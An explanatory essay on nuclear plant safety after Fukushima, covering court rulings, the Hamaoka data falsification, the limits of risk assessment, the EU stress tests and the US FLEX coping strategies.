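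The Tokyo High Court overturned that award on 6 June 2025. It held, in a passage quoted by TerraDaily, that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake. The shareholders had argued that the executives should have acted on the research, for example by putting an emergency power source on higher ground. The defendants answered that the risk was unpredictable and the research was not credible. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takeguro, in the only criminal case over the accident, according to *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power.

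These courts disagreed partly because they had different precautions in mind. The criminal case depended on whether the executives had a duty to stop the plant until they had dealt with the tsunami risk, and establishing such a duty would take strong evidence. Waterproofing a switchgear room is much cheaper, so weaker evidence can justify it. TEPCO had the 15.7-metre figure for almost three years, so the rulings in the executives' favour don't mean that the hazard was unknown. A regulator can reasonably demand precautions even when the evidence is too weak for a criminal conviction.

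The Supreme Court's reasoning about the state is also a good argument against relying on a sea wall alone, because a wall built for one calculated wave may fail against another. Watertight rooms and generators placed high up can help against floods of many heights and directions.

### The black swan dispute

Some commentators called Fukushima a "black swan", a term the writer Nassim Taleb popularised in a 2007 book. He meant an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and looks predictable only afterwards.

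In 2012, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, rejected the label "black swan" for the Fukushima tsunami. She pointed to the historical record of large earthquakes and tsunamis in the region, and worried that talk of black swans gives people an excuse to wait until after a disaster to act. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, uses the term more broadly to include events that analysts knew about but judged too improbable to matter, which would cover the tsunami.

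Much of this disagreement is about a word, but Paté-Cornell's worry is justified. TEPCO's executives could have acted on the warnings they had, and a label that hides this would make the next warning easier to ignore. The tsunami is therefore evidence that a list of hazards can fail even when the right information exists, and a poor example of a hazard that nobody could have listed.

### A combination and an unlisted failure

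The flood at the Blayais plant in south-western France came from a combination of familiar hazards. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a violent storm raised the water in the Gironde estuary, where the tide was already high, and drove waves over the plant's dykes. The designers had allowed for the tide and the storm surge, but not for wind-driven waves on top of them. Water ran into underground passages and disabled one of the two sets of pumps supplying Unit 1 with essential cooling water, as well as emergency cooling pumps at Units 1 and 2. The storm also cut some of the plant's grid connections and blocked the road.

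The reactors stayed safe because enough equipment survived. But Blayais was also partly a case of a dismissed warning, because Électricité de France, the plant's owner, had already concluded that the dyke needed raising and had postponed the work. French engineers reassessed flood protection across the country afterwards. The IAEA noted that floods elsewhere had exposed this kind of weakness before 2011, and that Japan's regulations had not adequately reflected foreign experience.

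A failure at the Byron plant in Illinois in January 2012 was closer to an unidentified hazard. Large plants receive three-phase power, carried by three conductors whose alternating currents peak in turn. An insulator broke in the switchyard, and Unit 2 lost one of the three phases. Designers had planned for the loss of the whole grid supply and had installed relays to disconnect a dead supply and start the diesel generators. Two relays had to detect a fault before that happened, and with only one phase missing, only one did. The plant stayed connected to the faulty supply, and motors drew too much current and tripped.

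The diesels were in working order, but they stood idle for about eight minutes until operators worked out what was happening and disconnected the grid by hand. The diesels then started normally. The NRC asked other US plants to check for the same weakness, and many had it. Byron's backup could supply power however the grid failed, but the controls that started it automatically depended on a list of ways the grid could fail.

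Experience can also reveal unexpected local effects of a well-known hazard. In August 2009, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake shook Unit 5 of Japan's Hamaoka plant several times as hard as its neighbours, partly exceeding the design limits. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, found that unusual ground conditions had amplified the motion, according to *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), a Kyodo report reposted by nuclear-news. A source told Kyodo that Chubu may have begun manipulating its earthquake data in response.

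### The falsified earthquake estimate at Hamaoka

Hamaoka stands on the Pacific coast, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Its reactors have been shut down since 2011. To restart Units 3 and 4, Chubu had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created after Fukushima, that it had correctly estimated the strongest shaking the site could face.

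Chubu told the regulator that it calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that an outside committee found employees had first chosen the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average.

An example with invented figures shows why a reviewer could miss this. Suppose honest calculations give peak accelerations of 800 to 1,200 gal, averaging 1,000. An employee who wants a lower figure picks a wave that peaks at 900, runs the model many more times, and keeps 19 results that also average about 900. The regulator receives 20 genuine calculations, and the representative wave is the closest to their average. The employee has falsified only the selection, and the evidence is in the results left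 out of the file.

The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments and lacked the material to judge the other 17. It concluded that the falsification began by about 2012, and that senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The managers had also harshly reprimanded the restart application team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation.

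In September 2023, the regulator broadly approved Chubu's maximum of 1,200 gal, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026). The regulator learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025. Chubu announced in September 2026 that it would withdraw both restart applications. The regulator's investigators have since reportedly put the violation in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty is expected before the end of the year, according to a Xinhua report by 张 (2026), *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*.

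The direct remedies are access to all the calculations, including discarded ones, and protection for employees who report misconduct. A wider search for hazards or a better model of the ground would not have solved the problem, because the hazard was already on the list and experts had studied it for years. Japan had replaced its regulator and tightened its rules after Fukushima, but the new regulator still approved the figure. Neither reactor restarted, so nobody ran a plant relying on that figure, but the case is a good reason to have some protection that doesn't depend on people estimating the hazard honestly.

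### What a risk calculation leaves out

Even in an honest probabilistic risk assessment, the calculated frequency of core damage, *F*, covers only the initiating events on the list:

*F* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *f* is how often each listed event occurs and *p* is the chance that it damages the core. The true total also includes *U*, the contribution of everything missing from the list. *U* can't be negative, so if the analysts get every listed term right, *F* is a lower bound on the true frequency.

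The omission matters more as the calculated risk falls. Suppose that listed events damage the core once in 10,000 reactor-years and unlisted ones once in 50,000. The true total is about once in 8,300, which is close to the calculated once in 10,000. If the owner then reduces core damage from listed events to once in a million reactor-years, while the unlisted events stay as they were, the calculated risk falls a hundredfold. The true risk falls less than sixfold, to about once in 48,000 reactor-years.

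Defenders of risk assessment have two good replies. The first is that analysts often use pessimistic values for the events they list, which may add more to the total than the omitted events would. The total would then be too high, but only by luck, since nobody chose the pessimistic values to match *U*. The second is that building the trees is more useful than the total, because it forces engineers to look for weak points. A large US study in 1975 drew attention to small leaks and operator errors four years before both figured in the Three Mile Island accident. The method can therefore reduce omissions, but a low total is still weak evidence that few remain.

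### Calculated and observed accident rates

One way to look for a large *U* is to compare calculated core-damage frequencies with history. For existing plants, these frequencies commonly fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In about 20,000 reactor-years, the world's power reactors have had three major core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi), or one in about 6,700 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima's three melted reactors separately gives five core melts, or one in about 4,000 reactor-years.

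It is fairer to count accidents here, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If accidents are independent and the expected number is *m*, the chance of three or more is 1 − *e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2):

| Assumed frequency, per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
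| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is consistent with an average of 1 in 10,000 but very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000.

The usual objection is that this average mixes reactors that have little in common. Chernobyl's design was unstable at low power, and no Western plant resembles it. Owners improved training and control rooms after Three Mile Island. Many calculations also cover only faults inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami can't show whether they were right. A modern reactor at an inland site with few natural hazards could well be much safer than the historical average.

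These are fair points, but they can be taken too far. If Chernobyl is excluded and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more accidents is still only about 2 percent. If Three Mile Island is excluded too, the chance of at least one accident is 18 percent, which more or less removes the conflict with the calculations. Somebody can find a reason why any reactor that had an accident was untypical, and if every such reactor were excluded, the record could never count against the calculations. A fairer test would choose the group of comparable reactors before the accident happens. Pooling can also understate the rate, because the count of three leaves out smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 in the United States in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

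The period since Fukushima is also too short to show whether accidents have become less frequent. Roughly 400 reactors running for 15 years make 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the old average of one accident in 6,700 reactor-years still held, there would be about a 40 percent chance of going that long without one.

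## How the EU stress tests measured the distance to failure

In 2011 European regulators told plant owners to assume that a flood had risen above the design level, or that the plant had lost its electricity, and to work out how much more the plant could withstand before its fuel overheated. This did not involve counting accidents or calculating their frequency.

The European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, asked for these stress tests on 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami. WENRA had a draft method ready by 21 April. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), made up of senior national officials and the European Commission, agreed on the final version in May. According to ASN (2011), France's nuclear regulator at the time, ENSREG's main additions to WENRA's technical work concerned the timetable, peer review and publication.

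### Raising the hazard, then taking away the safeguards

WENRA's *“Stress tests” specifications* (2011) describes a stress test as a reassessment of a plant's safety margins. A margin is the distance between the level designers planned for and the level at which something essential fails. If a plant designed for a 5-metre flood can still cool its fuel in floods of up to 7 metres, its margin is 2 metres.

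The test begins with natural hazards. For earthquakes, the operator states the design level and how the designers chose it, then estimates how strong the shaking would have to be before the plant lost a safety function or suffered severe fuel damage. The operator makes a separate estimate for the containment. For floods, the operator reports the water level the plant could survive, which buildings and equipment would flood first, and whether a warning would leave time to act. The operator must also consider an earthquake that breaks a dam and floods the site. The test covers storms and heavy rain more briefly, and the operator is not asked to estimate the maximum severity the plant could withstand.

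Along the way, the operator looks for cliff edges. WENRA's examples are the point at which water starts to flood the plant and the moment the batteries run out in a blackout. For each cliff edge, the operator says what could remove it or move it further away.

The next part of the test assumes that the plant loses power and cooling water, whatever the cause. The grid fails first, then the ordinary backup generators, then any backup of a different kind. The operator reports how long the batteries would last and how long the site could go without outside help before severe fuel damage became unavoidable. The plant then loses its main heat sink, such as the sea, followed by any alternative, such as a lake. Finally, it loses its main heat sink and AC power together. WENRA told operators to assume that every reactor on the site was affected at the same time, so they could not rely on one reactor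 to support another.

FANC's *“Belgian Stress tests” specifications* (2011), the Belgian regulator's version, specifies that no heavy equipment could reach the site by road, rail or water for 72 hours, though light portable equipment could arrive after the first 24.

In the last part, the operator assumes that cooling has failed and describes what staff could do before the fuel is damaged, after it melts and after it breaks out of the reactor vessel. The operator also describes how staff would protect the containment from hydrogen and high pressure, and examines spent fuel pools in a similar way. FANC told operators to judge these measures as if roads and communications were destroyed, radiation was high and instruments might have failed.

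| Part of the test | Starting point | Does the cause matter? | Does probability matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | Earthquake, flood or extreme weather | Yes | Often in setting the design level, but not in going beyond it |
| Lost power and cooling water | Grid, generators and heat sink fail in turn | No | No |
| Accident management | The fuel has lost its cooling | Mostly not, though the measures must be workable after an earthquake or flood | No |

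WENRA told operators to assume the loss of each line of defence "irrespective of the probability of this loss". It also noted that the results for lost power and cooling would apply to causes outside the natural-hazard part, such as a grid disturbance or sabotage. The missing phase at Byron nine months later was such a cause. A plant that had worked out how long it could last without AC power would have known roughly how much time it had. The test doesn't match Byron exactly, because it assumes a dead supply and a faulty one can also damage motors.

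This part of the test still depends on a list, though it lists a few things a plant could lose instead of the many possible causes. The scenarios assume that the batteries work until they run down. ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) puts additional failures outside the scope of these scenarios, though reviewers discussed some of them. At Fukushima Daiichi, Unit 1 lost its batteries within about 15 minutes of the flood, so the worst blackout in the European test was milder than the one that prompted the test. Failed instruments and missing power come up again under accident management, where the operator describes countermeasures but does not have to calculate a new survival time from the start.

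### Taking a plant through the test

The imaginary coastal plant, with some more invented figures, shows how the parts fit together. Its diesel generators are air-cooled. The engineers start at the design flood and raise the water in small steps:

| Flood level | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|
| 5.0 m | The sea wall holds |
| 5.5 m | Water covers the site but stays below the door sills |
| 6.0 m | The seawater pumps flood, and the plant loses its main heat sink |
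| 6.3 m | The diesels still run, and staff cool the reactor by boiling off stored water |
| 6.4 m | Water enters the electrical basement and disables both diesels |

The cliff edge is at 6.4 metres, so the margin is 1.4 metres. A ten-centimetre rise in water across the cliff edge takes the plant from being able to cool itself for days to station blackout.

The engineers then examine the blackout without the flood. A steam-driven pump feeds water to the plant's steam generators, the vessels in which heat from the reactor boils water, but the pump's controls need battery power. The batteries last two hours, and the steam generators take another two hours to boil dry. The fuel then starts to overheat. A crew would need five hours to fetch and connect a portable generator, which is an hour too long.

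The owner could fit a watertight door to the basement, which would raise the flood margin but would not help in a blackout that flooding didn't cause. Or it could instead write a procedure for switching off nonessential equipment. If that stretched the batteries to five hours, the fuel would stay cool for about seven, leaving the crew two hours to spare. The procedure costs very little and helps in a blackout from any cause, as long as the batteries stay dry. Engineers would identify the door from the natural-hazard part of the test and the procedure from the blackout part.

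Électricité de France (EDF) tested its own reactors in what France called complementary safety assessments. In France's national report, ASN says that an existing EDF reactor that lost every heat sink while its cooling circuit was closed would reach the cliff edge after about 100 hours, when the feedwater for its steam generators ran out. That is about 28 hours longer than the isolation period in the Belgian specification.

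At Flamanville 3, a newer design then under construction on the Channel coast, the feedwater tanks held enough water for about two days. According to ASN, staff could refill them from other tanks on the site, which would extend this to nine days. Heavy equipment would have taken more than two days to arrive, so the plant depended on the refilling system surviving whatever disabled the heat sink.

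According to ASN's *Complementary safety assessments*, EDF concluded that in every configuration it studied, the fuel would stay covered for longer than it would take to restore the heat sink. EDF estimated both times itself. In June 2012 ASN ordered the company to add a "hardened core" of equipment, including an extra diesel generator for each reactor, that could survive hazards well beyond the design basis.

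### What the tests left out

Critics objected to the scope before the results were available. *EU nuclear safety sweep accused of soft-pedalling*, an AFP report from May 2011, quotes Yannick Jadot, a Green member of the European Parliament, who blamed British and French lobbying for the stripped-down specification.

Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) repeated the complaint that the tests ignored ageing and design faults. A study for the Green group in the European Parliament, Greens/EFA (2011), made the related objection that the tests did not review defence in depth. WENRA's draft does state that licensing had already covered the performance of the ordinary safety systems and that the stress tests would not assess it again. It left out other safety issues on the grounds that national authorities had dealt with them in other reviews. European plants have a periodic safety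 review about every ten years, so it would be unfair to say that regulators ignored ageing altogether.

But ageing also affects the margins that the tests were supposed to measure. Suppose a pipe support could carry 1.5 times its design load when new, a margin of 50 percent. If corrosion has since removed a fifth of its strength, it can carry only 1.2 times the design load, and the margin is 20 percent. An operator working from the original drawings would still report 50 percent. The specification required operators to assess each plant as it stood on 30 June 2011, but allowed them to use existing studies. FANC went somewhat further than WENRA by asking operators to reassess their assumptions about how the safety systems would perform.

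Security caused a bigger political argument. ENSREG held that terrorism was outside its remit, and an ad hoc group of experts from the member states dealt with it separately. The official reason, according to EUbusiness, was that security is a matter for national governments. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* noted that the tests would still cover the loss of safety functions after any initiating event.

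When the tests were finished, ENSREG and the European Commission made the same argument in their joint statement, *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), pointing out that the results on lost safety systems were also useful for events such as aircraft crashes. The argument holds for a crash that cuts off the power, but not for one that breaks open a building or starts a large fuel fire, because the scenarios assume that services are lost and the rest of the plant is intact. Belgium's regulator, FANC, went further and included aircraft impacts, explosions, toxic gas and attacks on computer-based controls in its list of triggering events.

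Russia's invasion brought war to Ukraine's nuclear sites in 2022. That May, *The need for a stress test on safety related issues* (European Environmental Bureau and Nuclear Transparency Watch, 2022) called for a new European stress test that would cover acts of war.

### Three rounds of checking

Operators did the first assessments between June and October 2011. National regulators reviewed them, added requirements where they saw fit, and published national reports by the end of the year. From January to April 2012, an international team reviewed these reports.

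Seventeen countries took part: the fourteen EU members with operating reactors, Lithuania (which had shut its last one), and two neighbours, Switzerland and Ukraine. ENSREG counts over 140 reactors, and World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* counts 147.

More than 70 reviewers from 24 European countries read the national reports and sent in over 2,000 questions. In February they met in Luxembourg for two weeks, in separate groups on natural hazards, loss of safety systems and accident management. Each country's regulator had to appear before all three groups. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant there. Nobody reviewed their own country, and the regulator under review could comment on the draft but could not overrule the team. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who chaired the review, estimated the effort at about 500 person-years,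 or about three and a half for each reactor, in slides titled *The European stress tests, peer review and follow-up actions* (2012).

The reviewers rarely looked at a plant directly. In that round they visited one plant in France, which had 58 reactors at 19 sites, and one in Slovenia, which had a single reactor. ENSREG later arranged some more visits. For most plants, the international team had a national summary of an analysis that the operator had written in about five months. WENRA had allowed operators to rely on existing studies and engineering judgement because time was short.

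People at ENSREG's public meeting in January 2012 questioned whether the process was independent enough. Regulators defended it on the grounds that the operator holds the licence, has the main responsibility for safety and knows the plant best, while the national regulator checks the operator's work. In the UK, for instance, that check produced findings that the operators had not identified, which appear in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *National Final Report on European Council “Stress Tests”* (2011).

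A review of this kind can find a gap or a weak argument in an operator's submission. It is much less likely to catch an operator that has chosen its calculations to get the answer it wants, as Chubu did at Hamaoka. The European reviewers acknowledged a milder version of this problem. They found no indication that any plant was breaching its licence, but said the compressed timetable made it difficult to tell.

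### How long the plants could last

The reviewers' clearest figures are for station blackout. This table gives the time until fuel in the reactor exceeds its safe temperature limits, or fuel in a storage pool is no longer under water, if nobody takes any countermeasures:

| Reactor or pool | Time |
|---|---|
| Some boiling-water reactors | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised-water reactor at power | 1–4 hours |
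| Pressurised-water reactor opened for refuelling a few days after shutdown | 1–3 hours |
| Small pressurised-water reactor | about 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | more than 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding a reactor's entire core | 7–9 hours |

At Fukushima Daiichi, the first truck carrying a mobile power supply arrived more than six hours after the tsunami. A large pressurised-water reactor with no other means of cooling would have been overheating by then.

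Plants' countermeasures make a large difference. The fuel in a pressurised-water reactor could go more than 72 hours without damage if diesel-driven pumps fed the steam generators, and about 8 to 10 days with independent pumps from the fire-water system. Batteries were typically designed to last one to three hours, but some plants had tested theirs and found six to nine hours more realistic. One plant reported 20 hours if staff switched off nonessential equipment.

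The figures are hard to compare between plants. Most operators used pessimistic assumptions, but to different degrees. Most took a station blackout to mean the loss of all AC power, while some included only the loss of the supplies that protect against design basis accidents. In countries with many reactors, operators and regulators often reported by reactor design and left the details of individual plants to other documents.

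Some of the most useful findings were about small things. Valves that close automatically when power fails can shut off the cooling, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1. Electrically operated turnstiles could keep staff from reaching equipment they needed to operate by hand. Some plants kept their fire engines and mobile pumps in buildings that might collapse in an earthquake. Accident guidelines mostly covered reactors at full power, and no country had considered molten fuel in a storage pool. In 2012, the Commission counted 24 reactors without a backup emergency control room.

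### The margins that many countries did not measure

The natural-hazard part of the stress tests went much less well. ENSREG's reviewers found that operators had generally justified their design levels for earthquakes and floods, but that countries had assessed the margins beyond those levels inconsistently.

Engineers have two established methods for measuring a plant's margin against earthquakes. One estimates the shaking that each important component can survive, to find the plant's weakest points. The other puts the same information into a probabilistic risk assessment. Nearly half the countries used neither and cited generic margins, reasoning that a component built for a given earthquake must have some strength to spare. That is probably true, but a generic margin doesn't identify which component would fail first, so an owner can't use it to decide what to strengthen. For extreme weather,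 the reviewers found even the design levels unclear. Some countries had relied on recent historical data, much as Fukushima's designers had done for tsunamis.

Floods should have been easier to assess, because the instructions were to raise the assumed water level in steps and see what would flood, but only a few countries did this. Many argued that a flood above the design level was so unlikely that they could disregard it. The reviewers accepted this where a site's geography made such a flood practically impossible, and recommended that the other countries do the exercise properly.

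This was the most serious failure of the tests. Operators were supposed to set probability aside once they went beyond the design basis, but in many countries they cited low probability as a reason not to go beyond it, much as TEPCO had done. The reviewers' evidence suggests that the exercise was worth doing, because many countries that dismissed the flood had still found improvements by thinking about it informally, such as raising the openings into protected rooms.

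In the regulators' defence, methods for measuring margins were immature, few countries required them, and the schedule was very tight. Jamet told a ministerial conference in Japan in December 2012 that the evaluation of margins and cliff edges had been difficult and not always complete. Operators did much better at assessing the loss of power and cooling, and the reviewers judged that practically all of those assessments followed the specification. It is easier to calculate how long a tank of water will last than how a building will behave in an earthquake stronger than its designers considered.

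### A test that nobody could fail

The tests had no pass mark. WENRA's draft set no minimum flood margin, battery life or survival time, and left any action to national authorities. The European Commission emphasised that countries had taken part voluntarily and that it could not guarantee the safety of any plant, because legal responsibility was national.

The lack of a pass mark mattered because the reviewers found cases in which staff might have too little time to act before the fuel was damaged. ENSREG answered that the calculations were conservative, so the real time might be longer, and that planned improvements would help. Both points may be right, but with a pass mark, a regulator would have had to decide whether such a plant could keep running until the improvements were made.

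There are good reasons not to set a minimum survival time for every plant. It would be unfair because some operators calculate survival time more pessimistically than others, and it would have given them an incentive to choose more optimistic assumptions. A plant that met the minimum might also have stopped looking for improvements, whereas without one every plant had to propose some. The regulators' approach was probably better for finding weak points, but it was much weaker as reassurance to the public, because the absence of failures means little when a test has no failing grade.

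### From recommendations to national action plans

The reviewers asked for common guidance on natural hazards and safety margins, reassessment of those hazards at least every ten years, urgent work to protect containments, and measures to cope with extreme natural events. By then most countries planned to buy mobile generators and pumps, and over a third of European plants had adopted some form of hardened core. The Commission estimated the total cost at roughly €10–25 billion. ENSREG found that some schedules for fixing known weaknesses in accident management were unnecessarily slow.

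WENRA wrote the guidance, its *Natural Hazard Specific Guidance Documents*, to accompany a new set of common safety expectations for natural hazards. The documents cover earthquakes, external flooding and extreme weather. They addressed one cause of the poor results in 2012, which was that operators had no agreed way to measure a margin.

Each country drew up a national action plan, and experts reviewed the plans together at a workshop in Brussels in April 2013 (ENSREG, 2013). The work took much longer than the tests had. ENSREG's country pages list final reports for France in December 2020, Finland in March 2021, and the Czech Republic and Bulgaria in October 2023. Greenpeace (2021), which studied eleven plants in nine countries, criticised how unevenly countries had updated their plans.

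ENSREG published summaries of progress in 2019, 2021 and 2024 and plans no more, according to the European Commission. In 2026, fifteen years after the accident, some countries still had unfinished actions, and ENSREG was still following them individually. Countries outside the EU have also used the method. Armenia, for example, received a review of its action plan in November 2025.

Since 2017 European regulators have also held reviews of single safety topics, which the EU's amended safety directive of 2014 requires at least every six years. The first was on ageing, which Greenpeace had criticised the stress tests for leaving out. It covered large research reactors as well as power plants, and countries wrote action plans for it in 2019. The second, in 2023 and 2024, examined fire protection in 22 countries.

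These reviews have filled gaps and examined their subjects in more depth than the stress tests could. But each starts with a problem regulators already know about, so they improve the handling of listed hazards and are less likely to reveal an unlisted one. They also need scarce specialists. ENSREG (2023) reported that a lack of experts had forced it to reduce the scope of the fire review for certain installations. The 2012 reviewers had already warned that an exercise as large as the stress tests could not be repeated often.

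## How FLEX keeps a reactor cool whatever the cause

European regulators asked plant owners how long their fuel would stay cool without power and cooling water. The NRC told US owners to assume both had failed and prepare to keep the fuel cool for as long as necessary. The resulting programme, FLEX (short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies"), consists of portable pumps and generators, places to connect them, procedures for using them, and a way to get more equipment from off site.

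FLEX planners start with a lost safety function and ask how to restore it, whereas designers who work from a list of events start by asking which one might happen. If the pumps stop, the crew needs to get water to the fuel, whether the cause was a flood, a fire or a faulty relay.

### From events to functions

US operators already handled emergencies this way. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, though, engineers wrote emergency procedures for particular events, such as a broken coolant pipe. Operators had to identify the event and then follow the matching instructions. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room lamp showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. One water-level reading was high, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back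 the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

Plants then adopted symptom-based procedures, in which operators start from their instrument readings. They check whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the water around the fuel is close to boiling, whether something is carrying the heat away, and whether pressure is rising in the containment. If a reading is bad, they go directly to the steps for restoring the affected safety function. Under such a procedure, the operators at Three Mile Island would have had to keep the pumps running because the water was boiling, even if they never found the leak. They would still have needed to find the leak to close it off, but they could have protected the fuel first.

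The attacks of September 2001 led the NRC to apply similar thinking to damaged plants. In February 2002 it ordered owners to prepare for explosions or fires that destroyed a large area of the site. Nobody could list every combination of burnt rooms and cut cables that an aircraft might cause, so owners planned how to fight fires, limit damage to the fuel and reduce radioactive releases with whatever equipment was left. They bought portable pumps and wrote what the NRC calls extensive damage mitigation guidelines.

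Owners did not have to protect that equipment from natural hazards, and many had enough for only one reactor. The Near-Term Task Force recommended in 2011 that the NRC correct both weaknesses. The commissioners also told their staff to treat the programme as a model for post-Fukushima measures. Stephen Burns, then the chairman, quoted that instruction in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015).

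### The damage that owners must assume

The industry proposed FLEX in December 2011. On 12 March 2012, a year after the tsunami, the NRC issued EA-12-049, its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012). Owners had to submit plans by the end of February 2013 and finish the work within two refuelling cycles after that or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

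In 2019 the NRC turned the order into a permanent regulation, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, which is section 50.155 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Owners must assume that the plant has lost all AC power and normal access to its ultimate heat sink at the same time. They must still be able to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel pool and maintain the containment. Their plans must work across the whole site, so an owner with two reactors can't rely on one to support the other. The plans must also cover outside help for as long as the plant needs it. The same section now contains the older requirement on explosions and fires.

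Unlike the 1988 blackout rule, section 50.155 has no time limit and doesn't depend on how reliable the grid is, because the owner must assume the grid has failed.

Most of the practical detail is in a guide that the NRC has endorsed, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012). It describes the strategies as "not tied to any specific damage state" and divides the response into three phases:

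1. Staff use equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries, water tanks and steam-driven pumps.
2. They bring out portable equipment stored at the site.
3. They add equipment from elsewhere until the plant's own power and cooling systems are working again.

In the first phase, a small crew in a dark plant may have only minutes for some tasks, so it has to use equipment that is already connected. Portable equipment takes hours to set up but can run for days with refuelling. Outside supplies take the longest to arrive but are the least likely to be affected by the same disaster as the plant.

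The order was about natural disasters, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2016 edition of the guide notes that crews may also use the strategies when something else causes the same plant conditions. If the diesels at Byron had failed to start in 2012, for example, the crew could have used portable generators without knowing about the broken insulator.

### Spare sets, connections and outside supply

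The guide's basic rule for portable equipment is "N+1", where N is the number of reactors. A site with two reactors keeps enough pumps and generators for both, plus one spare set. The spare covers a pump that won't start or is away for repair. The guide requires reasonable assurance that N sets would still be usable after a natural disaster, so a site can lose the spare in the disaster and still meet the standard.

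Owners can store the equipment in one strong building or in several places far enough apart that a single event is unlikely to reach them all. Spreading it out helps against tornadoes, which destroy a narrow strip, but does little against an earthquake that shakes the whole site. FLEX stores also include machinery for clearing debris so that the equipment can be moved to where it is needed.

A portable pump only helps if workers can connect it to the reactor's pipes, so plants installed permanent fittings for hoses and cables, usually with a main connection and an alternative in a different place. At North Anna, a plant with two pressurised-water reactors in Virginia, Dominion's *Compliance Letter and Final Integrated Plan* (2015) lists new connections for feeding the steam generators, adding water to the reactors, refilling tanks and the spent fuel pool, and supplying electricity at three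 voltages. The company also built concrete pads where portable pumps could stand to draw water.

Owners have to train the staff who would do all this and show that they can finish urgent steps in time. The NRC's *Flexible Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016) endorses a method for checking the procedures. Dominion held walk-throughs and demonstrations in August 2014, and its staffing study concluded that the smallest crew normally on shift could carry out the plan.

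For the third phase, the industry set up two national response centres, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Phoenix, Arizona. They hold generators, pumps and other equipment that all US plants can use, and the plan is for this equipment to arrive within 24 hours of a request. The largest generators can power a plant's normal electrical system, which can then run some of the big cooling pumps that portable equipment on site can't.

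### North Anna's plan, hour by hour

Dominion's plan begins with both reactors at full power when the plant loses its grid connection, its emergency generators and the pumps that bring in cooling water. The control rods go in, and steam from each reactor's steam generators drives a pump that feeds water back to them. Valves release the rest of the steam into the air. This carries away the decay heat without AC power. Operators still have to adjust the flow of water, because too little would let the steam generators boil dry and too much would overfill them.

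The plan's main deadlines are as follows:

| Hours after losing power | Event or deadline | Time in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steam-driven pumps start | Very little, as no other pump is ready |
| By 1 | Staff begin switching off nonessential battery-powered equipment | 7 hours before the batteries run out |
| By 2 | Operators begin cooling down the reactors | 6 hours before the batteries run out |
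| 6 | The first outside help arrives | 2 hours before the batteries run out |
| By 8 | Portable generators supply the instruments | None, because the batteries are now empty |
| By 16 | Staff begin adding water and boron to the reactors | 10 hours after the first outside help arrives |
| After 24 | Outside resources are unlimited | On-site equipment has had to last until now |

Of the later steps, connecting the generator leaves the least time to spare. Suppose a crew needs five hours to fetch and connect one, as at the imaginary coastal plant. If the crew starts at hour 1, it finishes at hour 6 and has two hours to swap in the spare if the generator won't run. If it starts at hour 3, it finishes at hour 8 and has no time left to deal with a fault. Dominion shortened part of the job by installing power feeds for small generators that are already in place.

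Crews also have limited time to refill the tank that the steam-driven pump uses to supply the steam generators. To use invented figures, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power might give off an average of 1.5 percent of that, or 45 megawatts, over the first several hours. This heat boils away about 70 tonnes of water an hour, so a 500-tonne tank lasts about seven hours. The real time would be somewhat shorter, since the water also absorbs the heat stored in the reactor as operators cool it down. If a portable pump takes four hours to set up, the crew can wait at most three hours before starting.

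The reactors' own cooling water is less urgent. Some of it leaks past the seals of the large circulation pumps, and the rest shrinks as it cools. Colder water also slows neutrons more effectively, which could eventually restart the chain reaction, so operators add boron to absorb neutrons. They have 16 hours to begin and can expect outside help well before then.

If staff call a response centre at hour 1 and delivery takes the full 24 hours, the equipment arrives at hour 25. On-site generators therefore have to supply power for about 17 hours after the batteries would have run out. The spare set is most useful during this period, because a broken machine is hard to repair in a disaster and nobody can deliver another quickly.

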